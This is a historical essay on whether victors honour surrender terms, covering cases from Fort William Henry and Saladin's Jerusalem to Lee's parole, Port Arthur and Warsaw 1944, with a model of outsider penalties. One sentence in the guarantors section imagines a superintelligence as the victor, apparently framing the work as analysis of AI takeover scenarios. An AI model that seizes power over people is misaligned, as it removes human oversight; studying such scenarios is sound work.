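That afternoon warriors entered the fort looking for plunder and killed some of the sick. Early the next morning, as the column prepared to leave the camp, others dragged wounded men out of their huts and killed them. The warriors demanded packs, clothes and weapons, and French officers advised the British to hand over their baggage, hoping this would be enough. The attack then spread along the column and fell hardest on the rear, among the colonial troops and the women, children and servants who followed them.

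The French escort was small and did little. Montcalm and other officers hurried over and pulled some people away, though some warriors killed their captives rather than give them up. The warriors left with several hundred prisoners. The governor of New France, the Marquis de Vaudreuil, later ransomed many of them at Montreal.

Estimates of the dead vary widely. Jonathan Carver, a colonial soldier who escaped, wrote that 1,500 people were killed or captured. The historian Ian Steele compared muster rolls with records of those who later returned and, in *Betrayals* (1990), put the dead at between 69 and 184. Steele's range is wide because some people disappeared from the records without anyone reporting their deaths.

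### Loss of control and bad faith

Montcalm probably did not intend to break the terms. He had explained them to the chiefs beforehand, and he tried to stop the attack. The British responded by declaring the capitulation void, which freed the garrison to fight again and gave them grounds for keeping their French prisoners. Many of the western warriors did not return the following year, partly because they had carried smallpox home and partly because they resented how Montcalm had treated them.

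Montcalm was careless, though, at Fort William Henry in 1757. He knew the danger, because his allies had killed dozens of prisoners after the British surrendered Fort Oswego to him in 1756. He still gave the British column a weak escort and let it set out within reach of allies who felt cheated. Sir William Johnson showed in 1759 that the problem could be solved. He took Fort Niagara for the British with a large force of Iroquois allies, allowed them to plunder the fort, and got the French garrison away safely.

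The warriors could reasonably say they had broken no promise of their own. Montcalm had recruited them with the prospect of plunder and captives, then gave these up in the terms he signed with the British. He had in effect made two conflicting promises and lacked the force to keep both.

For a garrison considering surrender, the victor's sincerity matters less than whether he can control his troops. Concern for reputation therefore gives commanders a reason to provide escorts and enforce discipline as well as to offer terms sincerely. But it has little influence on the people who do the killing. French-allied warriors who lived a thousand kilometres away, for example, had little interest in whether the next British fort surrendered.

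The French received harsher terms when they later surrendered to the British because of what had happened at Fort William Henry. Whether it made British garrisons hold out longer is hard to judge, since few faced a French siege after 1757. At Louisbourg in 1758, General Jeffery Amherst refused the garrison the honours of war and made the men prisoners. He refused the honours again at Montreal in 1760, telling the French that he was punishing their troops for inciting Native allies to atrocities and for breaches of faith during the war. The Chevalier de Lévis, who had succeeded Montcalm, was so offended that he had the regimental colours burned to keep them out of British hands.

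It is less certain that Louisbourg was also revenge for Fort William Henry, though historians often present it that way. Amherst had battered its walls and the French had lost their ships in the harbour, so he could have insisted on harsh terms anyway. Other British commanders granted the honours of war to the French garrisons of Niagara and Quebec in 1759, so the penalty seems to have depended a good deal on Amherst personally.

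### Measuring the effect in modern wars

In *Until the Bitter End?* (2018), Lehmann and Zhukov treat surrender as a collective-action problem. A unit can win only if its members fight together, and each soldier's willingness to fight depends on whether he expects the others to do so. Soldiers look for clues in what their comrades did in earlier battles. Using data on conventional battles in wars between states from 1939 to 2011, Lehmann and Zhukov found that surrender spreads from one battle to the next, and that mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent.

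This supports part of the reputation argument, since it suggests that soldiers learn what happened elsewhere and act on it. It does not show that they respond to how the enemy treated prisoners. A soldier may surrender because he has heard that the neighbouring division collapsed, even if he expects a miserable captivity.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in 2002 that a state that respects prisoners encourages enemy soldiers to surrender. They thought this gave democracies an advantage because soldiers expect better treatment from them. In the spring of 1945, for example, German units went to great lengths to surrender to the Americans or British rather than to the Soviets.

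Even there, regime type is hard to separate from revenge. Germany had killed 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers it captured, so German troops had good reason to fear the Red Army whatever its government. Russia and Japan were both autocracies during their war of 1904–05, yet they treated each other's captives relatively humanely, according to Rutgers University's account of a century of prisoner treatment.

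Belanger (2014), in *Fear, Hope, and War*, notes that Reiter and Stam proposed the idea about prisoners without testing it. He used 222 of Morrow's records of how one side treated another, from 48 wars, to test whether states that complied more with the laws of war did better. On average they probably did, both in the fighting and in the final political outcome. The estimated benefit appeared in eight of the nine areas of law, including the treatment of prisoners.

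The exception was armistices, where compliance probably made outcomes worse. This makes the broader result harder to apply to surrender terms, since armistices are the closest match among the nine. The armistice estimate is based on partial violations because none of the 71 records showed complete disregard.

The favourable results also need some caution. A state that is already winning may find it easier to feed prisoners and spare cities, so good conduct could be a result of success. Where a rule could have been violated but no historical evidence showed whether it was, the coders filled the gap with typical rates of conduct. Belanger measured who won and did not count surrenders. Even a count of prisoners would be hard to interpret, because it would mix soldiers who chose to give up with those whose commander surrendered them, a distinction Lynn draws.

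### Surrender by telephone in Ukraine

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme, launched in September 2022, promises treatment under the Geneva Conventions to Russian soldiers who surrender. Soldiers can arrange their surrender by telephone or through a messaging app, and staff tell them where to go and how to approach Ukrainian lines.

In early 2024 the programme reported tens of thousands of enquiries but only a few hundred completed surrenders. The gap is hard to interpret, because some of the enquiries surely came from relatives, curious people or Russian intelligence, and a soldier who does want to surrender must first get past his own side. Ukraine was by then holding thousands of Russian prisoners, so most had surrendered or been captured without using the programme. It may have persuaded some of them that they would survive captivity, but nobody has measured this.

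Killing prisoners at the front can undermine a promise of safe surrender. In March 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Ukrainian forces had killed 25 Russian prisoners or incapacitated soldiers, and that Russian forces had killed 15 Ukrainian prisoners. Reports of killings by Russian forces later rose sharply. In February 2025 the UN monitoring mission said it had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers, in 24 incidents, since the end of August 2024. It recorded one such killing by Ukrainian forces over the same period.

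These are the cases investigators could document, so the true numbers are probably higher. Most of the victims had surrendered in small groups to whichever unit was in front of them, often by raising their hands without agreeing on any terms. A government can keep its promises in its prison camps and still fail to protect soldiers in the first few minutes after they surrender, when they most need protection.

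Both sides also have reasons to distort the news, since Ukraine wants Russian soldiers to believe that surrender is safe and Russian commanders want them to believe the opposite. Videos of killings spread within hours, far faster than word from Haarlem or Merv did, but a soldier in a trench may see only what his officers show him. Concern for reputation restrains a captor only to the extent that his conduct changes what the next soldier believes.

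### When terror pays and when the audience disappears

Some commanders have thought that too much mercy made their enemies less likely to surrender. *Surrender* (Daly, 2022) explains that during the Peninsular War in Spain, French governors obeyed Napoleon's orders to defend breaches that attackers could get through. Wellington's army therefore had to storm Ciudad Rodrigo and Badajoz in 1812 and San Sebastián in 1813. Each time, the British spared the French garrison and sacked the town.

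Years later Wellington wrote that killing the garrison of Ciudad Rodrigo would probably have saved him thousands of men at Badajoz. He may have been right. The French soldiers had learned that they could fight at the breach and still receive quarter, while the punishment fell on Spanish civilians, whom a French governor had less reason to protect. But his argument concerns men who refused terms and gives no reason to kill those who accepted them. The threat would have worked only if the French trusted him to spare a garrison that surrendered in time.

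A victor also has less reason to care about its reputation as fewer enemies remain to surrender. Allied treatment of German prisoners got worse at the end of the Second World War, when Germany could no longer retaliate and had no army left to persuade to surrender. But food was short and the Allies suddenly had millions of prisoners to feed, so supply problems may explain the change better than weaker incentives do.

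A Mongol case is more revealing because the victor's need for one man's cooperation rose and fell within about a year. Rukn al-Din Khurshah led the Nizari Ismailis, a Shia community known in Europe as the Assassins, who held dozens of mountain castles in Iran. In November 1256 he surrendered to Hülegü, a grandson of Chinggis Khan, on a written promise of safety. The historian Juvaini, who was there, says he drafted it.

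Hülegü treated Khurshah well at first and gave him gifts. Khurshah was useful because he could order the surrender of castles that might otherwise have taken years to starve out. Most of them surrendered, including Alamut, the most famous. Khurshah then travelled to Mongolia to see the Great Khan, Möngke, who refused to receive him and complained that some castles were still holding out. His escort killed him on the way back in 1257, and the Mongols killed his family and many of his followers in Iran.

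Juvaini approved of the killings, so he had no obvious reason to invent the broken promise. The Mongols kept it until Khurshah had delivered all the castles he could, then broke it. The garrison of Gerdkuh had still not surrendered, however. It had ignored Khurshah's orders to do so and held out until 1270.

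## Honour, religion and law on the victor's own side

Juvaini does not record anyone at the Mongol court thinking it shameful to break the promise to Khurshah. The penalty from the victor's own side (N) seems to have been close to zero. Other victors have faced jurists, judges and fellow officers who thought a promise to a beaten enemy was still binding.

### What the jurists taught

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues in *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war, that people owe good faith to every kind of enemy, including pirates and treacherous enemies. He also denies that the law of nations lets anyone escape a promise to an enemy by pleading fear, which matters because fear plays a part in nearly every surrender. He holds that the duty ends if the other side breaks its own commitments.

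Grotius came from a country that Spain still regarded as in revolt, and he applied the same rules to a ruler's promises to rebellious subjects. But he saw that because a sovereign may override its subjects' rights for the public good, it could promise a rebel his land and later use its ordinary powers to take it back. He thought the state could solve this problem by swearing an oath or by also making the promise to a third party.

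Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist writing in 1758, held that only a sovereign could make war, but he told sovereigns to keep their promises to rebels and to follow the ordinary laws of war in a civil war. He warned that nobody would rely on the word of a ruler who broke surrender terms, and that if a ruler hanged prisoners, the other side would hang his men in return.

Vattel's case for keeping treaties is mostly an argument from advantage. Legal Anthology's *The Law of Nations*, a commentary on his account of treaties, observes that he bases a state's obligations on its duties to itself and assumes that meeting them serves its interest. His reasoning is therefore weakest after a complete victory, when the ruler needs no more surrenders and fears no reprisals. Grotius based the duty on the reason and speech that enemies share as human beings, which the defeated keep after they disarm, but he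 had no way to make a victor care about it.

### Jerusalem, 1187

Saladin, the sultan of Egypt and Syria, destroyed the army of the crusader kingdom of Jerusalem at Hattin in July 1187 and besieged the city of Jerusalem in September. Balian of Ibelin, who commanded the defence, had sworn to stay in the city only one night when Saladin let him through to fetch his wife. He broke his oath after the inhabitants begged him to lead them and the patriarch told him that it did not bind him. According to a Frankish chronicle, Saladin took this well and gave Balian's family an escort to the coast.

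The defenders had refused an early offer of terms, and Saladin had then sworn to take Jerusalem by force, as the crusaders had in 1099, when they massacred its people. By the end of September his miners had brought down part of the wall. When Balian came out to ask for terms, Saladin at first refused.

According to Ibn al-Athir, Balian answered that if the defenders had no hope of mercy, they would kill their own wives and children, burn their goods and kill the 5,000 Muslim prisoners in the city. They would pull down the Dome of the Rock and the al-Aqsa mosque, then come out and fight to the death. Saladin consulted his emirs and gave way.

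He still had to find a way around his oath, which had made a massacre seem the honourable course. His advisers suggested that he treat the inhabitants as captives already taken by force, who would then buy their freedom. He needed this legal fiction to be merciful without breaking his word.

Each man was to pay ten dinars, each woman five and each child one or two (the chroniclers differ), within forty days. Anyone who had not paid by then would become a slave. Balian also paid 30,000 dinars for a group of the poor, numbering 7,000 in one account and 18,000 in another.

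Once Saladin took possession on 2 October, Balian's threats were worthless, but no massacre followed. Some of the emirs took bribes or smuggled people out, so the treasury received far less than it should have. The patriarch, Heraclius, paid his ten dinars and left with a great quantity of church treasure. Saladin's secretary, Imad al-Din, urged him to seize the treasure, arguing that the terms covered private property but not church property. Censorinus had used a similar distinction against Carthage.

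Saladin refused. According to Imad al-Din, he said the Franks would not understand the distinction and would accuse the Muslims of breaking their word, but would talk about his kindness if he kept to the letter of the agreement.

Many people could not pay the ransom. According to the Frankish chronicle, Saladin's brother asked for a thousand of them as a gift and set them free, and Saladin released many of the old. About 15,000 others were enslaved, more than half of them women and children, and Imad al-Din wrote with relish about what happened to the women. None of this broke the agreement, which had put a price on freedom in a city full of refugees.

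Saladin's motives are hard to separate. Islamic law treated a grant of safety as binding even towards unbelievers, and the Quran tells believers to keep treaties with polytheists who have kept theirs. But Tyre, Tripoli and Antioch were still in Frankish hands, so he also needed to persuade their garrisons that he would keep his terms, and his reply to Imad al-Din was about what people would say. His leniency also helped the Franks. He had let the garrisons of several other towns go to Tyre, which became the base for the Frankish recovery, and Ibn al-Athir blamed him for it.

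### Acre, 1191

That recovery brought the kings of England and France to Acre, a port north of Jerusalem, whose Muslim garrison surrendered on 12 July 1191. In exchange for the garrison's lives, its commanders agreed that Saladin would pay 200,000 dinars, free some 1,600 Christian captives, including about a hundred specified by name, and return the relic of the True Cross. Saladin had not approved these terms and was appalled by them, but he began to collect the money and the captives.

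Saladin then did not want to hand over the first instalment unless the crusaders released the garrison or gave him hostages. Richard I of England, who was now in command, told him to pay and trust the crusaders' word. The date for the payment passed. On 20 August Richard's soldiers led the prisoners out of the city and killed them in sight of Saladin's army. In a letter to the abbot of Clairvaux, Richard put the number at about 2,600 and said he had acted quite properly because the time limit had expired and the agreement was void.

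Under the rule Grotius later set down, Saladin's default might have released Richard from the bargain. But the default is a poor excuse for the killing, since the men who died were not responsible for it. Grotius thought a captor should not kill hostages for someone else's wrong.

Saladin's biographer Baha al-Din, who was with Saladin's army, gives two other explanations he had heard for the killing of the prisoners at Acre. One was revenge, and the other was that Richard was about to march south and did not want to leave so many prisoners behind him. The second would mean that Richard had much to gain from killing them, whereas the people Saladin let go at Jerusalem were mostly civilians who paid to leave. Richard also seems to have faced less moral restraint from his own side. Crusader chroniclers described his men as glad to avenge their dead, and none of his barons is known to have protested.

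Richard did spare some of the prisoners of higher rank, whom he hoped to exchange for the Cross and for Christian captives. This fits the argument in Gillingham's *Surrender in Medieval Europe* (2012) that profit helped create the chivalrous custom of sparing knights. In the early Middle Ages, victors in northern Europe routinely killed high-status men and enslaved women and children. As slavery died out there, a captured knight became valuable for his ransom, and knights came to see surrender as sensible and honourable. Because the custom grew partly out of ransom, it offered little protection to prisoners nobody would pay for.

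### Parliament's court for broken articles, 1649

Saladin and Richard each decided for themselves what they owed. In England in 1649, the winning side set up a court to decide it.

Parliament had beaten Charles I by 1646, and the last royalist garrisons had surrendered on written articles. These often let royalists recover their sequestered estates by "compounding", or paying a fine. Sequestration was Parliament's policy of confiscating the property of the king's supporters and of Catholics. Young (2018), in *The Gentry are sequestred all*, counts nearly 3,900 people who appealed against it, and more must have suffered it. Some royalists complained that committees and private litigants still pursued them for acts that the articles had forgiven.

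After a second war in 1648, Parliament had the king executed in January 1649. *Paper Oathes*, a study of trust and treaties in these wars, argues that part of the case for killing him was the fear that he would revoke any settlement and take revenge. His enemies therefore understood well why it was hard to trust a promise from someone who might regain power. Five months after the execution, Parliament passed legislation about promises its own side had made.

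British History Online's *An Act for the Relief of all such persons* (1911) gives the text of the law, which Parliament passed on 18 June. In the preamble, Parliament cites the "Faith of their Armies", pledged when the articles were signed, and says that keeping the articles concerns it "in Justice and Honor". Parliament named commissioners, any nine of whom could hear complaints. They included the senior judges, several army officers and John Bradshaw, who had presided at the king's trial.

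The commissioners could halt lawsuits, cancel judgments and order the return of property or its value, but could not award damages against the state or anyone else. A claimant had to prove, normally with a certificate from the general concerned, that the articles covered him and that he had not forfeited them. If two witnesses swore that he had since taken up arms against Parliament, he lost all benefit of the articles.

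The commissioners' decisions bound every court, committee and magistrate, "any Law, Order, or Ordinance to the contrary notwithstanding". On paper this largely resolved Grotius's difficulty, because courts and officials could no longer take back what a general had promised, although Parliament still could.

Parliament had also kept the scheme narrow. The Act would expire after a year and covered only articles that it had approved. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 6* records that members struck out words extending the Act to promises made at sea, and rejected a proviso about confirming articles that commanders had granted. They also made an exception for King's Lynn, a Norfolk port that had surrendered in 1643. An earlier ordinance about the town was to stand as if the new Act did not exist, so nobody there could use the commissioners to get round it. On the same day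 a committee recommended that five royalists under the Oxford articles get their estates back without a fine. The House agreed that the articles covered the five men but still made them pay a fine.

Parliament extended the Act for six months in June 1650, according to the list of statutes at British History Online. By 1652 it had lapsed with many complaints undecided. That August the Officers of the Army petitioned Parliament to make good all articles given to the enemy, "according to the intent of them". In September Parliament revived the commission for three years.

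The new law, reproduced in British History Online's *An Act for reviving a former Act for Relief of Persons* (1911), covered promises made by any officer ranked captain or above who had been in command at the scene, on land or at sea, in England, Ireland or Scotland. It excluded anyone who had helped the royal cause since the day of the king's execution, even in "Secret Councels". If Parliament had never confirmed the articles, the commissioners had to ask Parliament what to do and could only halt lawsuits and sales in the meantime.

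### The case of Sir John Stawell

The fullest record of how the commissioners worked is *The humble Petition of Sir John Stawell*, which prints the main documents. Stawell was a wealthy royalist who had surrendered at Exeter in April 1646. The Exeter articles promised that nobody who compounded would have to answer for acts relating to the war. Fairfax, the commanding general, promised to press Parliament to limit the fine to two years' value of a man's land. The only oath the garrison had to take was a promise not to act against Parliament.

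Stawell came to London that July, signed the promise and applied to compound. The committee demanded two further oaths, which the articles had ruled out, and had him arrested when he refused. The Commons then sent him to Newgate prison for treason. He stayed there for almost four years, while private plaintiffs won judgments of nearly £7,000 against him for his actions in the war.

In December 1650 a special High Court tried him for his life. The judges unanimously found him guilty. They also found that the Exeter articles covered him and that his application had been a proper submission, so they declined to pass sentence and referred the case back to Parliament. In July 1651 Parliament declared his estate forfeit, and trustees sold it.

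Stawell took his case to the revived commission in October 1652. Lawyers for the state argued that no lesser court could question an Act of Parliament. The commissioners overruled them, and in August 1653 they found for Stawell. He was to compound at the Exeter rates, with the profits already taken from his land counted towards the fine. He would then go free, and the purchasers would return what they had bought. The commissioners put his losses at more than £25,000. Three of the eight commissioners who signed the ruling, Bradshaw, Edward Whalley and Owen Rowe, had also signed the king's death warrant.

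The purchasers had a case as well. They had bought land under an Act of Parliament, some were tenants who had gone into debt to do it, and the state had spent the proceeds on the navy and other needs. They also blamed Stawell for his own troubles, saying in *An Answer of the Purchasers of the Lands* (1654) that others under the same articles had accepted the army's mercy in time and come to no harm. The account is hostile, but if it is right, the Exeter terms worked for men who obeyed the committee.

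Parliament sided with the purchasers. On 13 October 1653 it passed *An Act For confirmation of the Sale of the Lands and Estate*, which confirmed every sale, "Any Law or judgement to the contrary notwithstanding". The wording is close to that of the clause which had made the commissioners' decisions binding four years earlier.

In March 1654 the commissioners told Oliver Cromwell, by then head of state as Lord Protector, that the officials who handled fines no longer had the power to carry out their judgment, and that other petitioners were in the same position. Stawell put his losses at that point at about £42,000. His family recovered its lands only after the monarchy returned in 1660.

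Stawell kept his life but lost his land, apparently because the judges' scruples outweighed the small gain from executing him but not the larger gain from keeping his estate. To restore the estate, Parliament would have had to evict its own supporters or find a large sum to compensate them.

### Lee's parole, 1865

Robert E. Lee surrendered the main Confederate army to Ulysses S. Grant at Appomattox, Virginia, on 9 April 1865. Under Grant's terms, about 28,000 men went home on parole, "not to be disturbed by United States authority" as long as they kept their paroles and obeyed the law. Five days later an assassin shot President Lincoln. The new president, Andrew Johnson, wanted leading Confederates tried.

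In June a federal grand jury at Norfolk, Virginia, indicted Lee and other Confederates for treason. The judge, John Underwood, had already said publicly that the parole was a purely military arrangement and did not affect anyone's position in civil law. His argument was reasonable, because under the Union army's 1863 rules of war, a government that treated rebels as lawful enemies in the field could still try their leaders for treason unless an amnesty covered them. A general who promised protection from such trials was arguably exceeding his authority.

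Lee wrote to Grant on 13 June to ask whether the parole protected him. Three days later Grant told the Secretary of War, Edwin Stanton, that the government could not try paroled men for treason while they kept the terms of their parole, citing "good faith as well as true policy". He wrote that a breach would make every paroled soldier feel unsafe, and that some might decide their own promises no longer bound them. He added that Lincoln had approved the terms, and asked the government to order Underwood to quash the indictments.

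On 20 June the Attorney General told the prosecutor at Norfolk not to arrest the paroled officers for the time being. Grant testified to a congressional committee in 1867 that Johnson had kept asking when such men could be punished. Grant said he had answered that they could not be punished while they obeyed the law. People in Grant's circle later said that he had threatened to resign, though the letters of June 1865 contain no such threat. Johnson issued a general amnesty at Christmas 1868, and prosecutors dropped the case against Lee early in 1869.

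The parole may not fully explain why Lee was never tried, because the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, never stood trial either. Union cavalry had captured Davis in May 1865 without offering terms. The government held him in a fortress for two years and indicted him for treason, then dropped the case after the same amnesty. Officials feared that a Virginia jury would acquit him, and they might have hesitated to try Lee for the same reason. Grant's promise most clearly helped Lee by letting him live at home until the amnesty.

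### Honour or advantage

A sceptic can explain all these cases by self-interest rather than honour. Saladin wanted Tyre to surrender. Parliament passed its Act two months before Cromwell's army sailed for Ireland, where it would want garrisons to accept terms. The Act's forfeiture clause also gave defeated royalists something to lose by rebelling again. Grant did not want the tens of thousands of trained Confederate soldiers still at large to become guerrillas.

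J. C. Davis, in a lecture that The Cromwell Association published in 2014, reports that the word "honour" appears an average of twelve times per work in a searchable collection of English printed works from 1640 to 1660. When Parliament mentioned honour in a preamble, it was using ordinary political language, so the moral language in such documents does not establish its motives. Cromwell, by contrast, hardly ever spoke of his personal honour, and Davis thinks this helped him compromise.

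Conduct that went against the speaker's interest is better evidence. In August 1652 the officers petitioned Parliament both to honour the articles of surrender and to pay soldiers' overdue wages out of confiscated land, though every royalist who recovered his estate under articles left less land to pay them. The officers had destroyed the last royalist army in England at Worcester nearly a year earlier, and few garrisons anywhere were left to win over. They were quarrelling with Parliament at the time, and broken promises were a useful grievance, but only because enough of them thought the army's word had been at stake.

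The commissioners who found for Stawell also had little to gain, since he was unpopular and powerless and the state's lawyers opposed him. Young describes Bradshaw as a fair and honest lawyer who had spent years advising Parliament's committee on sequestration appeals, which gives some reason to take him at his word here. The High Court's refusal to sentence Stawell is less impressive, because the judges left the decision to Parliament and so avoided blame from either side.

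Grant's letter openly mixes the two motives. The timing helps to separate them, since nearly all the Confederate armies had surrendered by mid-June and he needed no more capitulations. He still had a practical worry about the men he had paroled. He also had a personal stake, separate from the national interest, because he had signed the terms himself. Johnson, who governed the same country and had the same reason to fear guerrillas, reached the opposite conclusion.

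Saladin's refusal to take the patriarch's treasure is the hardest case to interpret. Imad al-Din valued the treasure at 200,000 dinars, the same sum that the garrison of Acre later promised for its life, and Saladin let it go although he had a plausible legal excuse for keeping it. If Imad al-Din reported him accurately, Saladin did this to protect his reputation, though he spoke of the reputation of Muslims in general. A ruler who feels that a breach would disgrace his religion is partly answering to his own side, so N and F can be hard to tell apart even in one man's mind.

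### Who was owed good faith

These norms protected only people the victor's side considered entitled to them, which often excluded rebels. In March 1649, three months before it passed the Act on articles, Parliament executed the Duke of Hamilton and Lord Capel, who had led royalist forces in the second civil war. Both argued that army officers had promised them their lives when they surrendered. The court, with Bradshaw as president, held that such a promise protected them from soldiers but not from civil justice. Underwood reasoned in much the same way about Lee's parole. In 1799 the queen of Naples went further and denied that a sovereign could negotiate with rebels at all.

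Religion and nationality could matter more than rebellion. In October 1644 Parliament forbade its officers to give quarter to Irishmen, or to Catholics born in Ireland, who fought against it in England, and told them to exclude such men from every capitulation. When Parliament's forces hanged thirteen Irish soldiers after taking Shrewsbury in 1645, Prince Rupert, the king's nephew and general, hanged thirteen of its men in reply. A government thinking only of its own soldiers' safety would probably have dropped the rule, so prejudice seems to explain it better than advantage.

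At Clonmel in Ireland in May 1650, Cromwell lost perhaps 2,000 men in a failed assault. The garrison then slipped away at night, and the mayor obtained terms for the townspeople without mentioning that the soldiers had gone. Cromwell was furious when he found out and could have claimed that the trick voided the agreement, but he kept it. The townspeople were largely Irish Catholics, whom Parliament had excluded from capitulations in 1644, but Cromwell was now trying to conquer a country full of walled towns and needed others to surrender.

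European writers also denied full protection to peoples they called savage or uncivilised. Vattel, who was generous to rebels, held that an army fighting a "savage nation" that gave no quarter could punish any of that nation's people it captured. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that the rules between civilised nations could not apply to "barbarians", because they would not reciprocate. The British army's legal manual of 1914 likewise confined the laws of war to civilised nations. In wars with "uncivilized States and tribes", it left the commander to use his discretion and follow whatever rules of justice and humanity he thought suited the case.

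Mill's reason depends on the weaker side actually breaking its agreements, but in practice the stronger side decided who was capable of good faith, and it usually wanted something from the people it was judging. The United States government was breaking treaties with Native nations while it left Lee alone at home in Virginia.

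## Foreign powers as witnesses and guarantors

When the victor decides for itself who deserves good faith, the weaker side may hope that outsiders will hold the victor to its word. Some outsiders have influence because the victor wants their good opinion, as with foreign lenders or, for a superintelligence, perhaps other AIs. Others can retaliate, for instance because they hold the victor's captured soldiers. A guarantor is an outside power that promises in advance to ensure the terms are kept.

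In the earlier inequality, A stood for the penalty from outsiders. It depends on whether they learn of a breach, whether they care, and what they can do about it:

A = V × C × H

V is the chance that outsiders find out, C is the chance that they then respond, and H is how much their response harms the victor. Suppose a besieger values a foreign loan as much as avoiding 1,000 casualties. If the lenders have a 50% chance of hearing about a breach and, if they do, a 20% chance of refusing the loan because of it, the expected penalty is equivalent to 100 casualties (0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000). That is too small to deter him from sacking a town whose plunder he values as much as avoiding 300 casualties. If V, C or H is zero, outsiders give no protection.

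### Port Arthur, 1894 and 1905

Port Arthur, now part of the Chinese city of Dalian, is a naval harbour at the tip of a peninsula in Manchuria. Japan took it from China by assault in November 1894 and from Russia by agreement in January 1905.

In 1894 Japan was seeking to end the treaties that let Western consuls, rather than Japanese courts, try Westerners living in Japan. Britain had agreed in July to give up this privilege, and the United States signed a similar treaty on 22 November, the day after Port Arthur fell. The Japanese government wanted to show that its army fought by European rules. It attached an international lawyer, Ariga Nagao, to the force that attacked Port Arthur, and let foreign correspondents and military attachés travel with it.

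Japanese troops broke into the town on 21 November and spent several days killing people, including many unarmed inhabitants. Estimates of the dead range from one or two thousand to about 20,000. Far Outliers' *Reporting from the Sino-Japanese War, 1894* (2005) reproduces James Creelman's first cable to the *New York World*, in which he called the massacre "the first stain upon Japanese civilisation". He wrote that the horrified correspondents had left the army together, and he reportedly refused a Japanese bribe to tone the story down.

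The government had strong reasons to avoid the massacre, though its soldiers had little to gain from a treaty about consular courts. *Relapse into Barbarism?*, a study of the massacre, describes it as contrary to army policy, damaging to Japan's campaign for recognition as a "civilized state", and out of keeping with the army's generally restrained treatment of Chinese civilians and prisoners in that war. The troops had found the mutilated remains of captured comrades on their way in, and some Chinese soldiers had changed into civilian clothes. That may explain the first day's killing, but it explains the following days less well.

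Outsiders learned of the massacre within weeks. The American Secretary of State, Walter Gresham, warned the Japanese minister in Washington that the massacre could cause trouble for the treaty in the Senate. The Japanese foreign minister claimed in a statement that most of the dead in civilian clothes had been soldiers in disguise, and Japan punished nobody. The Senate still approved the treaty in February 1895.

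Ten years later Japan besieged a Russian garrison in the same port. On 1 January 1905 its commander, General Stoessel, wrote to General Nogi that he "found further resistance useless", according to The Spectator (1905). Under the eleven-clause agreement they reached, the garrison became prisoners and had to hand over the forts, the ships and maps of all the mines. If the Russians destroyed or altered any forts or ships after the signing, the agreement would be void and Japan could act as it liked. According to the Manawatu Herald's *The Fall of Port Arthur* (1905), officers and civil officials could keep their swords and necessary belongings, and go home on parole until the end of the war, "in consideration of the brave defence".

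Japan carried out these terms. *The War*, a column of newspaper telegrams from that week, reported that five thousand Russian regulars had marched out and that a Japanese force had then entered the town to keep order. It also reported that non-combatants could stay if they wished, and that 82 officers had so far chosen captivity over parole. Nogi received Stoessel courteously, and in the photograph of their meeting the Russians wear their swords.

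The Japanese government kept its word despite some opposition at home. Tokyo newspapers objected to granting honours to men who had blown up their warships after offering to surrender. The Russians had done most of this before the signing, when no clause forbade it. But one correspondent reported that they went on destroying ships and supplies afterwards. If he was right, Japan had an excuse to cancel the agreement and did not use it.

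Foreign opinion had become more valuable to Japan by then, because it was paying for much of the war with loans raised in London and New York. Its bonds rose in London on the news of the surrender, and it borrowed again in March. Another massacre in front of foreign correspondents could have made the March loan more expensive. Ariga was again the army's legal adviser and helped with the negotiations. He had been at Port Arthur in 1894, so his presence cannot explain the difference.

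The difference may have other explanations. The Chinese defenders in 1894 never received terms, whereas an orderly handover in 1905 kept angry soldiers away from the people they had been fighting. Russia also had a large army in Manchuria and held some Japanese prisoners, so it could have retaliated. Japanese soldiers may have respected Europeans more than they did the Chinese, but they showed restraint elsewhere in 1894, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

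Nogi also had good reason to want a surrender. Japan had already lost more than 50,000 dead and wounded in the siege, and *The Great Siege*, by a correspondent who questioned the garrison afterwards, puts the Russians not in hospital at about 27,200, enough to defend the forts they still held. This better explains why Nogi offered terms than why Japan kept them once the Russians had handed over their guns. Foreign opinion probably helped at that stage, as did the fact that Japan gave up little by sending a few hundred officers home.

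### Warsaw, 1944

On 1 August 1944 the Home Army, an underground force loyal to the Polish government in exile in London, rose against the German occupation of Warsaw. The Germans treated captured fighters as bandits and shot many of them. In the district of Wola, SS and police units killed tens of thousands of civilians within days.

The Allies could follow some of this as it happened. Lieutenant John Ward, an escaped British prisoner who had joined the Home Army, radioed coded messages to London from 7 August until the end of September. In the first, he reported that German tanks had driven through the streets with women tied to them so that the Poles would not fire.

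In *The Warsaw Commune*, the Polish socialist Zaremba (1947) complains that the rights of the Home Army's soldiers were still in doubt while the Allies were celebrating the liberation of Paris. He blames the Soviet Union, which did not want to recognise an army loyal to the Polish government in London. Britain and the United States finally issued parallel declarations on 29 August. The American one, printed in the Department of State Bulletin as *Declaration Concerning Polish Home Army* (1944), stated that Germany must treat all armed forces fighting it according to the laws of war, and that it was not doing so in Warsaw. Both governments declared the Home Army part of the Polish armed forces and warned that they would hold Germans personally responsible for reprisals against its members.

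By then the Western Allies held hundreds of thousands of German prisoners and were advancing towards Germany, so German officers had to consider that they might soon be prisoners themselves. But the killings did not stop at once. When the Germans took the Old Town on 2 September, they murdered wounded fighters in its hospitals. On 27 September, as the Mokotów district surrendered, German police shot more than a hundred fighters who had climbed out of the sewers nearby.

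At the end of September the Home Army had almost no food left, and the Soviet army across the river was not coming to help. Zaremba writes that the Home Army's commanders had asked London, the Western Allies and the Soviets for reinforcements and set 1 October as the last date for holding out. On 2 October they signed a capitulation with the SS general Erich von dem Bach at Ożarów, outside Warsaw.

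The Germans made these promises:

- Fighters would have the rights of prisoners of war under the Geneva Convention of 1929, including those whom the Germans had captured since 1 August. The regular army would take charge of them.
- Civilians had to leave the city, but the Germans would not punish them for their part in the rising or for earlier political activity, and would spare them as much suffering as possible.
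- Poles could remove objects of artistic, cultural and religious value, and the German command would try to protect the public and private property left behind.

In return the Home Army handed over its weapons and its German prisoners, though it briefly kept a few armed units in the city to maintain order.

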